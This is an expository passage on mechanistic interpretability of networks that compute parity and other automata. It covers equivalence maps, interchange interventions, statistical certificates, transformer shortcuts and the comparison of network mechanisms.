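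A hidden vector determines the network's outputs on every further input, and in a minimal automaton those outputs determine the state. If the network is equivalent to the automaton, each reachable hidden vector therefore maps to one state, and the map respects the start state, the outputs and the transitions. Conversely, any map that respects these is a bisimulation, so such a map exists exactly when the network is equivalent to the automaton.

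The map from the network's hidden states to the automaton's states can be as complicated as the task itself. For example, a network could store the whole string as one exact fraction and leave the output function to compute the parity. To find the automaton's state from that fraction, the map would have to decode the string and count the 1s, which is the computation we wanted to attribute to the network.

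A network equivalent to an automaton must have at least as many different hidden vectors as the minimal automaton has states, because the map from hidden vectors to states reaches every state. We can learn more from a map to the states of a larger automaton, but equivalence doesn't guarantee that one exists. For example, an automaton that counts 1s modulo 4 and accepts at 0 and 2 is equivalent to the parity automaton. A network that only flips a bit at each 1 is equivalent to both, but it has no map to the counter's four states because its hidden state doesn't record whether the count is 0 or 2.

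A simple map from the network's states to the automaton's states is more informative than a complicated one. Michalenko and colleagues looked for one in their networks, using minimal automata with up to 14 states. Non-linear decoders were no more accurate than linear ones, and neither kind recovered the exact states very well. Merging certain states into "superstates" improved accuracy more than merging states at random did. But an exactly equivalent network must keep every state of the minimal automaton distinct. So either these networks, which only had to reach a threshold accuracy, were not exactly equivalent, or the correct maps were more complicated than the decoders.

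### Swapping hidden activity on parity

An interchange intervention tests whether part of a network carries specific information. The network reads a base prefix and, in a separate run, a donor prefix. The experimenter then replaces some of the base run's hidden numbers with the donor's and lets the network continue. If those numbers carry the parity, the output should follow the donor's parity.

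For example, the parity network with two hidden numbers, u and v, reaches the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and it accepts if u − 2v is less than 1/2. The table shows the output immediately after the swap.

| Base vector | Donor vector | Donor's parity | With the donor's u | With the donor's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | odd | (1, 0): reject, correct | (0, 0): accept, wrong |
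| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | even | (2, 0): reject, wrong | (1, 1): accept, correct |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | odd | (1, 1): accept, wrong | (2, 0): reject, correct |

Over all nine combinations of base and donor vectors, swapping u alone gives the donor's parity six times, as does swapping v alone. Swapping both works every time, but only because it reproduces the donor's run. So neither number carries the parity by itself. If we give the halving network a second hidden number that only counts symbols and never affects the output, swapping the first number alone always works. Both networks are equivalent to the parity automaton in exact arithmetic, but they store the parity differently.

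*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) adds a control by comparing donors in the same state as the base with donors in a different state. If the proposed states are real, only a donor in a different state should change the output much. The study used transformers trained on sequences from random processes with known hidden states. When those states were hard to infer from the sequences, the effects of the two kinds of donor no longer differed.

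### Thirty networks with the same accuracy

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ran the interchange test on 30 trained recurrent networks. Each had six hidden units and gave the correct parity for all 64 binary strings of length six. The base prefix, the donor prefix and the rest of the string had three symbols each, which gives 512 combinations. For every set of hidden units, they calculated the exact probability that the output followed the donor's parity. A swap that changes nothing would succeed about half the time, because half the donors have the same parity as the base.

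For each network, they then found the smallest set of units with a success rate above 90%. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

These numbers show that the networks spread the parity over their units in different ways, but not necessarily that they use different algorithms. In a linear network, for example, a change of coordinates can spread one hidden number over several without changing how the network works. The size of the smallest set also depends on the threshold. In one language model that He and colleagues studied, the best pair of components had a success rate of 95.8% at one point in training and 93.7% at the next. With a threshold of 95%, the smallest set therefore grew from two components to three, although the model's accuracy hardly changed.

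He and colleagues also compared two networks of noisy units. The first is recurrent and has four units. At each step, every unit computes the parity of the other three, with a 78% to 85% probability of being correct. The second is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it with about 70% reliability. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later.

In the recurrent network, the first unit's starting bit reaches the output by three routes, and every other unit's bit reaches it by two. Two copies of a bit cancel in a parity, so only the first unit's bit affects the output. He and colleagues chose the chain's reliability so that in both networks the output equals the input with probability 57.8%, whatever the other units' starting values, so no number of such trials can distinguish the networks. Recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20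 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials. Comparing the outputs after one or three steps would also reveal a difference.

They prove more generally that, for any chosen number of steps, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward equivalent that behaves identically. The feed-forward network has a separate copy of the units for each step. Because its number of steps is fixed, it can't match an automaton on strings of every length. Agreement on all lengths therefore rules out some mechanisms that are still possible when agreement is shown only on short strings.

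### What the statistical certificates guarantee

The 512 combinations were few enough to calculate every success rate exactly. Larger networks have too many inputs for that, so He and colleagues designed statistical tests, which they call certificates. The certificates for the arithmetic controllers are instead proofs that a program can recheck. A typical claim to test is that some set of at most three units has a success rate above 90%. The test runs one random intervention at a time and may stop at any point to accept the claim. If the claim is false, the probability that the test ever accepts it is at most a chosen level α, such as 5%, however long the experiment runs and however the experimenter chooses the next intervention.

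The number of interventions needed depends mainly on how close the success rate is to the threshold. If the best set succeeds 94% of the time and the threshold is 90%, any valid test that is certain to assert the claim eventually needs at least 293 interventions on average at α = 5%. The test that He and colleagues designed for such claims took a median of 1,280. At a success rate of 91%, the minimum average rises to 5,230 and the median to 22,500.

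A common alternative in language models is to measure every candidate set on the same batch of inputs and report whether any exceeds the threshold. With batches of 100, this method produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. The new test produced none in 3,600 trials.

However, a claim can be certified even if the network fails on almost 10% of interventions, and the certification holds only for the distribution from which the experimenter draws the inputs. It also doesn't show that the network is equivalent to an automaton.

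### Maps that are too powerful

Interventions don't help show that a network computes the way the automaton does if the experimenter can transform the hidden vector in any way. Researchers often transform this vector before swapping part of it between inputs, because a network may not store each variable in its own units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that unrestricted transformations can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, even under these swaps, called interchange interventions. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer retains all the information about the input. Roughly speaking, a powerful enough transformation can then recover the input and compute whatever variable the algorithm needs.

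Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Anna met Tom, and Tom gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Anna". When the interchange tests used a powerful non-linear transformation, models with random weights passed all of them, although these models couldn't do the task. With linear transformations, only a fully trained model came close to passing them all.

The theorem doesn't apply to the two-unit parity network, because that network reaches only three hidden vectors and so loses most of the information in its input. For networks that keep more information, an interchange result is good evidence about mechanism only if the map is simple, and researchers haven't agreed on how simple it must be.

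### Shortcuts through the automaton

Following an automaton step by step has a practical drawback for a transformer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that each state depends on the previous one, so the transformer needs more layers as the number of state updates grows.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer can simulate an automaton without tracking its state symbol by symbol. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string. Every automaton has a shortcut that combines transitions and needs only about log₂ T layers for strings of length T. For parity, 0 means "keep the state" and 1 means "switch it". On 1011, the first layer combines 10 into "switch" and 11 into "keep", and the second combines these into "switch", which changes the starting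 state Even to Odd. A string of 1,024 symbols takes ten layers.

Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. A single layer can compute parity, because attention can count the 1s and the rest of the layer can determine whether the count is even or odd. These solutions are exactly right on strings up to the chosen length.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best run was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. Liu and colleagues didn't claim that the trained networks used the shortcuts from their proofs. But on parity, accuracy fell on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training, as we would expect from a network that counts the 1s and has learned which counts are even. Accuracy also fell on longer strings. An LSTM made no errors in either test. Transformers trained to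 write out each state and to favour recent positions also generalised.

### How trained transformers track state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. At each layer, they replaced the hidden activations for part of the sequence and measured whether the answer changed. They also trained linear probes to read the current order from each layer.

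Li and colleagues found that the length of the sequence the models could handle roughly doubled with each layer, as in the log₂ T shortcut. A model that followed the automaton step by step would handle one more rearrangement with each layer, and they found no evidence of this. Some models first computed whether the total number of two-object swaps was even or odd, then used a similar doubling process to find the rest of the answer. In some cases, models learned different mechanisms when only the order of their training data differed.

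Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and failed beyond it. The models that used only the doubling process generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others. In the others, the even-or-odd part of the answer stayed correct after the full order had become unreliable. Knowing the mechanism therefore helped to predict errors that tests at the training length would have missed. Li and colleagues caution that a model using one of these mechanisms must show the matching pattern, but showing the pattern doesn't prove that a model uses the mechanism.

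A transformer that writes down its intermediate steps can work more like the automaton. According to *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), such a transformer can retrieve the previous state from the text it has already written.

### Comparing the mechanisms of two networks

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either one works. They call an explanation of a network's algorithm an interpretation, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

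One test of whether two networks work in the same way makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a variant's hidden vectors are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks work in the same way, a variant should be closer to its own original about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If a variant is always closer to its own original, the score is 0.

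Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. For each algorithm, they made 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, so the score also reflects partial similarity. However, 96% accuracy leaves room for the networks to behave differently, so the scores may partly reflect differences in behaviour rather than mechanism.

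The same method could compare a trained network with one built directly from an automaton's transition table. A high score would suggest that the trained network also moves between the automaton's states. But the comparison allows only linear transformations, so it could miss a match between networks that store the same states in very different ways.

### When the mechanism doesn't matter

A proof of equivalence is enough for someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs, since it determines the output on every string. Evidence about mechanism is usually weaker, because a successful interchange test on short strings doesn't rule out an error on a longer one.

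The mechanism matters when the proof doesn't cover the case at hand. For example, the halving network and the two-unit network are both equivalent to the parity automaton in exact arithmetic, but only the two-unit network remains equivalent in single precision. This difference comes from how the two networks store the parity, so knowing only that they are equivalent in exact arithmetic isn't enough to predict it. Knowing the mechanism can also make a proof computationally feasible, as it did for the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues.

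Some proofs of equivalence also provide information about mechanism. A proof with regions gives an explicit set of hidden vectors for each state of the automaton. It therefore predicts that all later outputs stay the same if we replace the whole hidden vector with another from the same region, even one that no string produces. It may not predict the effect of replacing only some of the units, because the mixed vector can fall outside every region. In the two-unit network, this happens when we mix (2, 0) and (1, 1).
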